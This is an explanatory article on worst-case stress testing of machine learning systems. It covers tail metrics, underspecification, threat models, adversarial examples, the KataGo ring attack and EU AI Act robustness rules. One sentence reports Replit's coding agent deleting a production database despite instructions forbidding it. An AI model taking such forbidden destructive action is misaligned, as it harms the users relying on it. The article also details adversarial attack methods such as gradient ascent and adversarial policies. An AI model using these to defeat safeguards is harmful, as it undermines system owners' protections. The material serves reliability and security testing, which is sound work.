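# Worst-case stress testing of machine learning systems as a reliability method

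## What average accuracy leaves out

Worst-case stress testing is a way to judge how reliable a machine learning system is. The tester looks for the inputs, operating conditions or groups of people on which the system does worst, and measures how badly it does there. Ordinary testing measures average performance on typical cases, and the two results can be far apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and to pass a group under a stricter test, a model had to answer every variant correctly on all four tries. The same five models passed only 85.8% of the groups on average.

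A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by collecting example inputs with their correct outputs and running a program that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are close to the correct ones. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one input. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the loss is often 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. For a model that predicts a quantity, it can be how far the prediction is from the correct value.

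A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so in held-out testing developers set some examples aside at random and compute the loss on those. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good held-out result as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution, meaning data with the same kinds of input in the same proportions. The contract does not cover individual cases or data from other distributions.

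### Mean, maximum and tail average

Suppose an emergency dispatch centre is choosing between two models that predict how many minutes an ambulance will take to arrive. The loss is the error in minutes, and the centre checks both models on the same twenty calls. Model A is off by 2 minutes every time. Model B is off by 1 minute on eighteen calls, by 4 minutes on one and by 18 minutes on another.

| Quantity | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
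|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | Sum of the losses divided by 20 | 40 / 20 = 2 | (18 + 4 + 18) / 20 = 2 |
| Maximum loss over the twenty calls | Largest single loss | 2 | 18 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | Mean of the two largest losses | (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 | (18 + 4) / 2 = 11 |

On the mean, which is the usual measure of average-case performance, the models tie. Most dispatchers would still not regard them as interchangeable.

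The worst-case loss is the largest loss over an allowed set A, which contains the inputs, conditions or distributions the tester has decided to count. In symbols, it is max ℓ(x) over all x in A, where ℓ(x) is the loss on input x. The phrase "worst case" has no meaning until A is specified. If A contains only the twenty recorded calls, Model B's worst-case loss is 18 minutes. If A contains every address in the district at every hour of the year, the worst-case loss is at least 18 minutes, but twenty calls are not enough to determine the exact figure.

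The tail average, which the literature calls conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, lies between the other two. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) compute it for a sample of N losses by choosing a share τ, sorting the losses from largest to smallest, and averaging the first τN of them (rounding up). The result is the mean when τ is 100%, and it approaches the maximum as τ shrinks towards zero. For uses such as medical decision support and driving, Löhr and colleagues call a model unsafe if it has a low mean error but a heavy upper tail of losses, and Model B is a small example of such a model.

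A tail average adds little to the error rate when the loss can only be 0 or 1. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the tail average is then the error rate divided by the chosen share, capped at 1. Every such classifier with a 2% error rate has a tail average of 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 over its worst 5%. The ambulance example uses minutes for this reason.

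The result changes if the model's answers vary from run to run, because the expected loss on one input can then be any number between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every input. A system that picks one at random for each input is still 90% accurate, but its average loss over the worst 10% of inputs is 0.2, compared with 1 for any of the five classifiers alone.

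A 0-or-1 loss also gives a formatting slip the same weight as a disaster. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, for this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that always fails on the same few tasks can also have the same mean success rate as one that fails at random, though a user could plan around the first agent's failures. Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score but exclude safety violations from it, because averaging would hide the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

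The maximum is much harder to compute than the mean. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws usually give a decent estimate of the mean, but they may miss the input where the maximum occurs. Checking every input is rarely possible either. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 grey image can stay as it is or move one shade up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374.

### One failure in a billion

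In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use a short calculation to show how much random testing can reveal about rare failures. They study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. But they point out that taking an attacker's view is also useful where no attacker exists, because it estimates how a system would handle the worst inputs it might meet by chance.

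Suppose one system never fails and another fails on one random input in a billion, so the second system's failure probability per test is p = 0.000000001. A tester runs n = 1,000,000 random tests on the second system.

- The chance that one test passes is 1 − p.
- The chance that all million tests pass is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly e^(−np) = e^(−0.001) = 0.9990005.
- The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − 0.9990005 = 0.0009995, or just under 0.1%.

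The flawed system has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests without a failure, and the perfect system always passes, so a tester who sees no failures has learned almost nothing about which system was tested. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the flawed system requires about three billion tests, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

Whether such a rare failure deserves attention depends on how often people use the system and how much harm a failure does. In aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Language models handle so many queries that the volume alone makes rare failures matter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.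 At that volume, a one-in-a-billion failure happens daily, but a test of a thousand queries would almost certainly miss it.

A directed search might do better, since it uses the result of each test to choose the next. Suppose a system has three settings with 1,000 possible values each, and fails at exactly one of the billion combinations. If the loss rises whenever any one setting reaches its bad value, regardless of the other two, the tester can sweep through the settings one at a time and find the failure within 3,000 tests. But if the loss is flat everywhere except at the failing combination, directed search does no better than random testing. Directed search therefore helps only when the loss also rises at inputs that partly resemble the failing one, which is often true of trained models but not guaranteed.

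Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will make it misbehave either. This inference depends on the adversary being powerful. In the same paper, they complain that other researchers quickly refute most published defences against adversarial examples because the original evaluations were wrong or incomplete. A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it occurs, so the tester still has to estimate its frequency separately.

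### Checking a stated requirement

Stress testing began in engineering, where testers expose a structure to strains far greater than those of normal use. Banks adopted the method in the early 1990s and their regulators followed, according to *A Wider Field of Vision* (Demekas, 2015). A bank stress test calls for a scenario that is "severe yet plausible" (Cihak, Oura and Schumacher, *Back to Basics*, 2019), such as a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

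In machine learning, D'Amour and colleagues base a stress test on an explicit requirement, which states in advance how the model should behave and can be contradicted by evidence. The test then evaluates the model on inputs designed to reveal violations of that requirement. Held-out testing checks only aggregate performance on the training distribution, and stress tests check the other requirements. Most stress tests are not worst-case tests. A stress test is worst-case when its requirement covers every member of an allowed set, as in "no address in the district gives an error above ten minutes".

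D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

**Stratified tests** split an ordinary test set by some feature and compare performance across the parts. For example, the test images for a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs can be sorted by skin type. In one such set of roughly 4,100 images, about 2,600 showed one middle skin type and only 109 showed one of the darker types. A model that got all 109 wrong would lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy, so it could still score well overall while being useless to those patients. However, 109 images are too few to estimate the error rate for that group precisely.

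**Shifted tests** measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specified way. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. ImageNet-C, for instance, is a copy of a standard set of photographs with pixelation, simulated snow and other corruptions added. D'Amour and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the clean photographs and 19.7% on the same photographs under the heaviest pixelation. Changing the camera or how the pictures are collected also produces a shifted test, often a more realistic one.

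**Contrastive tests** compare a model's outputs on matched inputs. The tester changes one detail that should not affect the output and checks whether the output changes. In one study, testers examined a model that scores how similar two sentences are. They compared its score for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with its score for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking". If the model has not linked the profession to a gender, the expected difference is zero. An average over a whole test set can easily miss this kind of fault, because each score may look reasonable on its own and the fault appears only when the scores are compared.

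### Equal scores, different models

Even a high held-out score does not make stress testing unnecessary, and D'Amour and colleagues explain why with the concept of underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave quite differently on other data, and because the procedure selects models only by score, which one the developer gets is partly chance.

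The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast. The model has two parameters, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D individually. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so infections double about every three and a half days and the two forecasts fit the early curve equally well. But the predicted peak is about 30% of the population infected at once with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart, and the pair that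 the fitting program returned depended on its starting value of D.

Holding back some of the early case counts for testing would not have helped, because both forecasts fit those days too. Telling them apart requires data from later in the epidemic, or outside knowledge such as how long patients stay infectious.

With underspecification, one copy of a model may have a fault that another lacks, even if the two differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image, language and medical models. A plain mismatch between training and use is different, because training again would reproduce the fault. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label in the training photographs,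 so any model trained to do as well as possible on them would use it. Because of underspecification, a stress-test result applies to the particular model tested, and a developer who retrains the model has reason to run the test again.

Later work mostly agrees. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared more than 500 models on five properties: ordinary accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to adversarial manipulation, how well stated confidence matched actual accuracy, and the ability to flag inputs unlike the training data. With a few exceptions that seemed specific to single datasets, the five were largely independent, as one would expect from underspecification, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial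 time series, connects the problem to data that carry only weak information about what is being predicted. With such data, many parameter settings reach nearly the same loss, and two of them can disagree sharply on individual cases.

Increasing model size may reduce some of the disagreement between models trained from different seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much such language models differ in their predictions of text. The predictions diverged partway through training, then slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. They also converged faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones.

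### The order of the work

Someone running a worst-case test first defines what counts as a failure and which inputs are allowed. They can do this with or without a threat model, which in security work describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The tester then searches for the worst input. If the search finds nothing, they must determine whether the model is sound or the search was weak, and then estimate how likely failures are in use. Language models and agents also need repeated runs and reworded prompts, since one success on one wording proves little. The tester then moves from single inputs to whole populations, finding the change in population or setting that would do the most damage, checking whether stress-test results predict performance in use, and measuring the error rate of the worst-off group, which matters for both reliability and fairness. Finally, the tester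 decides how much the combined results can establish.

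## Stating the failure and the allowed inputs, with or without an attacker

The tester writes down what counts as a failure and which inputs are allowed before searching, because the same model can pass or fail depending on either.

For a classifier, a failure may be any wrong label or only certain ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the developer may care only about malicious programs that the model labels harmless. When the model predicts a quantity, the tester needs a threshold for how large an error counts as a failure. The dispatch centre could count every error above ten minutes, or only those where the ambulance arrives later than predicted.

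The allowed inputs need to be stated as precisely as the failure. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, rejects instructions such as "robust to dissimilar inputs". A model may handle new data from its own field well and fail entirely on data from an unrelated field, so the statement has to specify which changes in the inputs matter for the intended use.

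### Small changes, physical conditions and operating ranges

Much research on adversarial examples starts from an existing input and allows small changes to it. The tester chooses a way to measure the distance between two inputs, and a limit written ε (epsilon). The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs at most ε away from x. A common distance for images is the max-norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tester changes them to 0.25, 0.48 and 0.90. The changes are 0.05, 0.02 and 0, so the max-norm distance is 0.05. The new image is inside the ε-ball around the original if ε is 0.1, but outside it if ε is 0.03.

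Every input in a test set has its own ball. Carlini and colleagues define the worst-case loss in this setting as

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ],

where y is the right answer for x, f(x′) is the model's output and L is the loss. If the loss is 0 or 1, and 300 of 1,000 test images have at least one error in their balls, the result is 0.3. The maximum over all the balls together is 1, since a single error is enough. Robustness scores of this kind are therefore averages of many local worst cases. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that such an average is not a worst-case guarantee.

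Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual distances. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks within a max-norm ball of radius 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels and left the digit readable, the model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

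Physical conditions need a different description, because a change in lighting can alter every pixel without changing what is in the picture. The tester lists the conditions and gives each a range. For a road-sign detector, these might be a distance of 5 to 60 metres, a viewing angle of up to 45 degrees, any hour of daylight, and rain up to a stated rate. The tester should also state whether the conditions can combine, because a detector may work in low sun or with a wet lens but fail when both occur. Equipment and people also cause disturbances, such as the sensor noise, sensor failure and typing errors included in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications.

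A declared operating range is broader still, and covers every input the developer says the system can handle. The *Guideline* requires developers to specify this range. The system must process inputs within the range correctly, and detect inputs outside it instead of trying to process them. If the ambulance model's range is every address in the district, a call from outside the district should produce a warning instead of a number. The developer must base the range on the intended use, because any model can pass if the range includes only inputs the model already handles correctly.

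### Every allowed input needs a right answer

The loss on an input is meaningful only if the input has a right answer. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the allowed changes form a max-norm ball of radius 0.5, every pixel can move to 0.5, so any image of a digit can become the same uniform grey square. A deterministic classifier gives that square one label. If the test set has ten digits in equal numbers, that label is wrong for 90% of the starting images, so no deterministic classifier can score above 10%. The tester learns nothing about the model from this result, because the grey square is ambiguous.

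When ε is small, the tester can assume that the right answer for x is also right for everything in its ball. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. Much of the appeal of ε-balls is that nobody has to label the new images by hand. The assumption fails as ε grows. In the MNIST experiment, a ball large enough to include the images with altered backgrounds would also have contained images of other digits. But the altered images were still readable, so a tester could allow them under a rule such as "change anything except the digit and its immediate surroundings" without making the task unsolvable.

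A tester who photographs objects under varied conditions knows the right label for each picture because they know what was in front of the camera. But thick fog can hide a stop sign so completely that nobody could recognize it from the picture. The tester can exclude such pictures or make "cannot tell" the right answer for them. To identify such pictures, the tester can show the worst inputs found to people who don't know the intended label.

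That check does not help with the ambulance model, because an invented call from an address with no recorded calls has no arrival time to compare with the prediction. The centre would have to drive the route or simulate the traffic, and any error in the simulation would become part of the measured loss.

### How an attacker changes the test

A security test also needs a definition of failure and a set of allowed inputs, but it takes them from a threat model. The attacker's goals determine which errors count as failures. A targeted attack must cause a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack can cause any wrong answer. The attacker's capabilities determine which inputs are allowed. The threat model also states what the attacker knows, which ranges from everything about the model, including its parameters (white-box access), to little more than its answers to queries (black-box access).

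Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers' capabilities by what the attacker must preserve. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable while evading a copyright detector, but can crop or re-film the picture because viewers won't mind. A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

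| Question | Reliability test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what picks the input in use? | Weather, equipment and ordinary users | An opponent with a goal |
| Does likelihood matter? | Yes, for deciding which failures to repair first | The chance of an attack matters more than how often the input occurs naturally |
| What may the tester know about the model? | Anything that helps the search | What the threat model grants, which is usually best set high |
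| Can a safeguard outside the model settle the matter? | Only if it works whatever caused the error | Yes, if it removes the attacker's access or motive |
| What does a pass mean? | The search found no failure among the allowed inputs | The search found no successful attack within the attacker's stated limits |

Unlike the weather, an attacker can respond when a developer retrains the model. Gilmer and colleagues note that any procedure for generating inputs that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. Chance failures should therefore be easier to repair than deliberate ones, as long as the conditions of use stay the same.

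How often an error occurs naturally matters much less to an attacker. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer but disagreed with part of it, lists other properties that matter for security, such as whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. Whether the failures a search finds resemble those that occur by chance is a separate question.

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker understands the whole defence, except for a small secret that is easy to replace, such as an encryption key. A reliability tester has even less reason to work with limited access to the model, because fog can trigger a failure whether or not anyone has studied the model's parameters. A failure found by studying them is just as real as one found by accident.

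In practice, the two kinds of test differ most in the safeguards they call for. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe fraudsters who took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office by passing its face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes. They recommend registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys. That would stop many impostors, but it would not make the camera recognise an honest taxpayer in poor light. A safeguard against chance errors, such as having a person review every rejection, has to work whatever the cause.

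*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a method for building safety arguments for autonomous systems. The method separates attacks from natural variation such as sensor noise. A developer may leave attacks out by arguing that they are irrelevant to a particular use, if a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use approves the argument. The developer still has to search for unknown weaknesses to natural variation.

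A pass applies only within the stated limits. If the claim for a defence covers only changes up to a certain size under one distance measure, Carlini and colleagues do not count a successful attack under another measure as a break, although they consider it useful research. In a reliability test, a failure outside the allowed inputs may mean that the tester chose the wrong set, because the test should have included any condition that occurs in use.

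### Whether a reliability claim needs a threat model

Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation needs a threat model even when its purpose is unrelated to security, because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Without a threat model, they say, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If nobody has said which changes to the input are allowed, a defender can dismiss every failure as unfair, and a critic can "defeat" any model by swapping the picture for a different one.

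This shows that a claim needs limits, but the limits need not describe an attacker. "No address in the district gives an error above ten minutes" involves no attacker, and one address with an error of eleven minutes refutes it. The definition of failure replaces the attacker's goals, and the set of allowed inputs replaces the attacker's capabilities. Nothing has to replace the attacker's knowledge, because the address refutes the claim however the tester found it. Knowledge matters only when the claim is about how hard failures are to find, as in "nobody can find a failure within 1,000 queries".

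The disagreement is partly about the term "threat model". Carlini and colleagues define it broadly, as the conditions under which a defence should hold and the exact guarantees it gives, and a good reliability requirement would nearly meet that definition. But the term can lead a tester who isn't concerned with attackers to imagine one anyway, and to leave out inputs that no attacker would bother to choose, such as a sign half covered in snow.

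A reliability test therefore has a written requirement in place of the threat model. For the road-sign detector, it could look like this:

- **Failure:** a stop sign is present and the detector does not report it.
- **Allowed inputs:** the ranges of distance, angle, daylight and rain given earlier, in any combination.
- **Right answer:** taken from a survey of where the signs stand, leaving out pictures in which people cannot see the sign.
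- **Outside the range:** the detector reports that it cannot judge.
- **Result:** the highest miss rate found for any combination of conditions, with the search budget and the tester's access to the model.

### Unrealistic attacks and the cost of robust models

Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small ε-ball. Many of these papers presented the work as security research, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, but found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can cover the licence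 plate or coat it with a spray that overexposes the photograph.

In a "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. Many defences against small changes to inputs lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. If a defence reduces accuracy from 95% to 90%, the average number of inputs needed to get an error falls from 20 to 10.

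Goodfellow objects that ordinary test sets don't represent real use either. He thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. In one comparison he co-wrote, a defended image model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Gilmer and colleagues aim this criticism at security papers and exempt work with other motives. For reliability, small changes are still a useful first check. Carlini and colleagues agree that ε-balls do not match real threats well, but they think a model that fails inside one will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They add that a model that passes inside one may still fail under those conditions. A reliability tester who stops at ε-balls would also miss the knocked-over stop sign, which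 wind can cause without an attacker.

Raff and colleagues ask when a robust model, meaning one that is hard for an adversary to subvert, is worth its cost. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They start with a model that is 95% accurate and assume that 1% of inputs are attacks, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that all errors cost the same. In 10,000 predictions:

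- The ordinary model makes 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 errors on normal inputs and 100 on attacks, for a total of 595.
- A robust model with the same error rate on both kinds of input breaks even at 595 / 10,000 = 5.95% errors, or 94.05% accuracy.

A robust model that loses more than about one percentage point of accuracy is therefore not worth building, even before counting the cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one now and should first consider measures such as restricting access and auditing predictions.

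They acknowledge that the conclusion depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. They mention a fraudulent loan whose proceeds disappear abroad, which can cost a lender far more than mistakenly approving an honest borrower. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation favors the robust model until its accuracy falls to about 47%. They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, companies whose models become part of other companies' software, and targets that offer attackers a high reward.

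This calculation covers whether to use a robust model, and a developer who decides against one may still need to test for chance failures. A robust model might not fix those failures anyway, since Raff and colleagues note that robustness to attack does not commonly improve accuracy on natural data.

### The Go programs

Results from the board game Go show how much it matters who picks the inputs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

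A player can lose a game simply because its opponent is stronger, so a loss alone does not show a malfunction. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle of wins. Their adversary beat KataGo, which could beat human professionals, but amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary was clearly not the better player, so it had to be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing at a strength that Wang and colleagues estimate is well above that of the best human players. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. These positions have a right answer, and human players can find it. More search by KataGo helped somewhat, but the adversary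 still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end home hardware.

People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. They did not measure how often it affects ordinary games, but it was evidently rare enough to go unnoticed. An opponent who seeks the failure can produce it reliably. One team member, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The same player even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. If one opponent in 10,000 knew the method and won 97% of the time, KataGo's average loss rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

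Repairs worked against the known attack but not against new versions of it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary won none of 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at a stronger setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed KataGo for another year. The developers added examples of newer attacks to the training, but another ring attack still won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even with KataGo searching deeply.

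Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against that defender. The final defender beat all the adversaries from the earlier rounds. But a separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games against it. This adversary won less often when the defender searched more deeply. Switching to a different kind of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

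The repaired program may be reliable enough for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but it would be a poor choice for a high-stakes match against an opponent who has time to prepare.

### Errors and attacks in Article 15

European law also separates chance failures from attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring. Paragraph 4, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks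 to address.

The same mistake by a model can thus fall under either paragraph. Paragraph 4 applies if glare hides a stop sign from a detector, while paragraph 5 applies if someone puts a sticker on the sign to fool the detector. The *Guideline* notes that adversarial examples generally reflect weaknesses in the model that matter beyond attacks, so one test can inform both paragraphs.

Writers on the EU AI Act use "robustness" inconsistently, so readers have to check which meaning applies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses it to mean resistance to deliberate interference in discussing Article 15, and covers non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the legal requirements into technical checks, lists stress testing with extreme loads and edge cases under resilience, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, under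 robustness to attacks.

Article 15 and the AI Act's other high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed these rules in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late.

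The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Article 15, but it allows the Commission to limit the article's application to some products where other EU law gives equivalent or better protection. The rules apply to systems already on the market when they take effect only if the systems' design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Providers who prepare now therefore have no official standard for testing an "appropriate" level of robustness, and must write the failure criteria and the allowed inputs themselves.

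## Searching for the worst input

A written requirement defines a set of allowed inputs and a loss, and the tester searches for the allowed input with the largest loss. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found. The choice of search method depends mostly on whether the tester has access to the model's internals and how many tests the tester can run.

### Following the gradient

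A tester who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the input increases. The tester uses these rates to adjust the input so that the loss rises, keeping the parameters fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls.

Gradient-based search needs a graded loss. A 0-or-1 loss changes only when the answer flips, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Testers usually replace it with cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. Cross-entropy is near 0 when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

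The standard method is projected gradient ascent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update rule

new x = Π[ x + α · sign(gradient of L at x) ],

where α is the step size, "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set back to the nearest allowed one. Take the three-pixel image from earlier, with brightness 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, and let ε be 0.1 and α be 0.04.

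- Suppose the slopes at the starting image are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.02. Their signs are +1, −1 and +1.
- The step gives 0.24, 0.46 and 0.94. Every pixel is within 0.1 of its starting value, so the projection changes nothing.
- The loss should rise by about 0.04 × (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.02) = 0.045.
- If the signs stay the same, the third step reaches 0.32, 0.38 and 1.02. Each pixel is now 0.12 from its start, and the projection pulls the image back to 0.30, 0.40 and 1.00.

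The method is powerful because the small effects of many pixels add up. In a 28 by 28 image where the loss has a slope of size 0.01 for every pixel, changing each pixel by 0.04 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by 784 × 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0.31. If the tester picked the directions at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the loss would typically change by about 0.011, which is 28 times smaller.

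Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, an input that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall, so testers repeat it from many random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at inputs that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much worse inputs, though they allowed that an isolated maximum with a much higher loss could exist.

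Gradient-based search suits small changes to pixels. Using it to test the effect of distance or rain requires the gradient of the loss with respect to those variables, so both the model and the program that renders the scene must be differentiable. Many simulators are not. Outside testers of a commercial model often see only its outputs, so they cannot compute the gradient directly.

### Searching with outputs alone

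Without gradients, the tester can only try an input, record the loss and decide what to try next. Random sampling chooses each input without using the earlier results. It is easy to run on many machines at once and can reach any part of the input space, but it scales badly with the number of parameters. If a failure occurs only when each of 25 parameters lies in the bad half of its range, the failing region is 1 part in 2^25, or about one in 34 million, and a million random draws have about a 3% chance of hitting it.

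**Evolution strategies** concentrate sampling where losses are high. The best known is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes in detail. For example, a tester could use it to search for the distance and viewing angle at which the road-sign detector misses the most signs, starting from 30 metres and 20 degrees.

1. **Sample.** The program draws six settings from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the starting point.
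2. **Rank.** It runs the detector at each setting and sorts the settings by miss rate. The worst three are 36 metres at 28 degrees (40% missed), 38 metres at 23 degrees (35%) and 34 metres at 24 degrees (31%).
3. **Move.** The new centre is the average of those three, 36 metres and 25 degrees. Hansen's default gives the top-ranked settings more weight.
4. **Reshape.** In all three settings both distance and angle were above the old centre, so the program stretches the distribution along the diagonal on which the two rise together.
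5. **Rescale.** If successive moves keep pointing the same way, the program takes larger steps. If they cancel out, it takes smaller ones.

CMA-ES then samples again. Because it uses only the ranking, the search runs identically if the tester replaces the miss rate with its square. It copes with losses that have jumps and many local maxima. Small samples per round usually make the search faster and large ones make it less likely to get stuck, so Hansen recommends restarting it several times with a larger sample each time. He advises the user to rethink the quantity being optimised when many settings tie, which is another reason to avoid a 0-or-1 loss.

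**Bayesian optimisation** uses more computation to choose each test. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. For any untried input, the surrogate gives a predicted loss and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, for example by adding twice the standard deviation to the predicted loss. An input with a predicted loss of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.60, while one with values of 0.35 and 0.15 scores 0.65. The program would test the second input because its loss could turn out to be higher.

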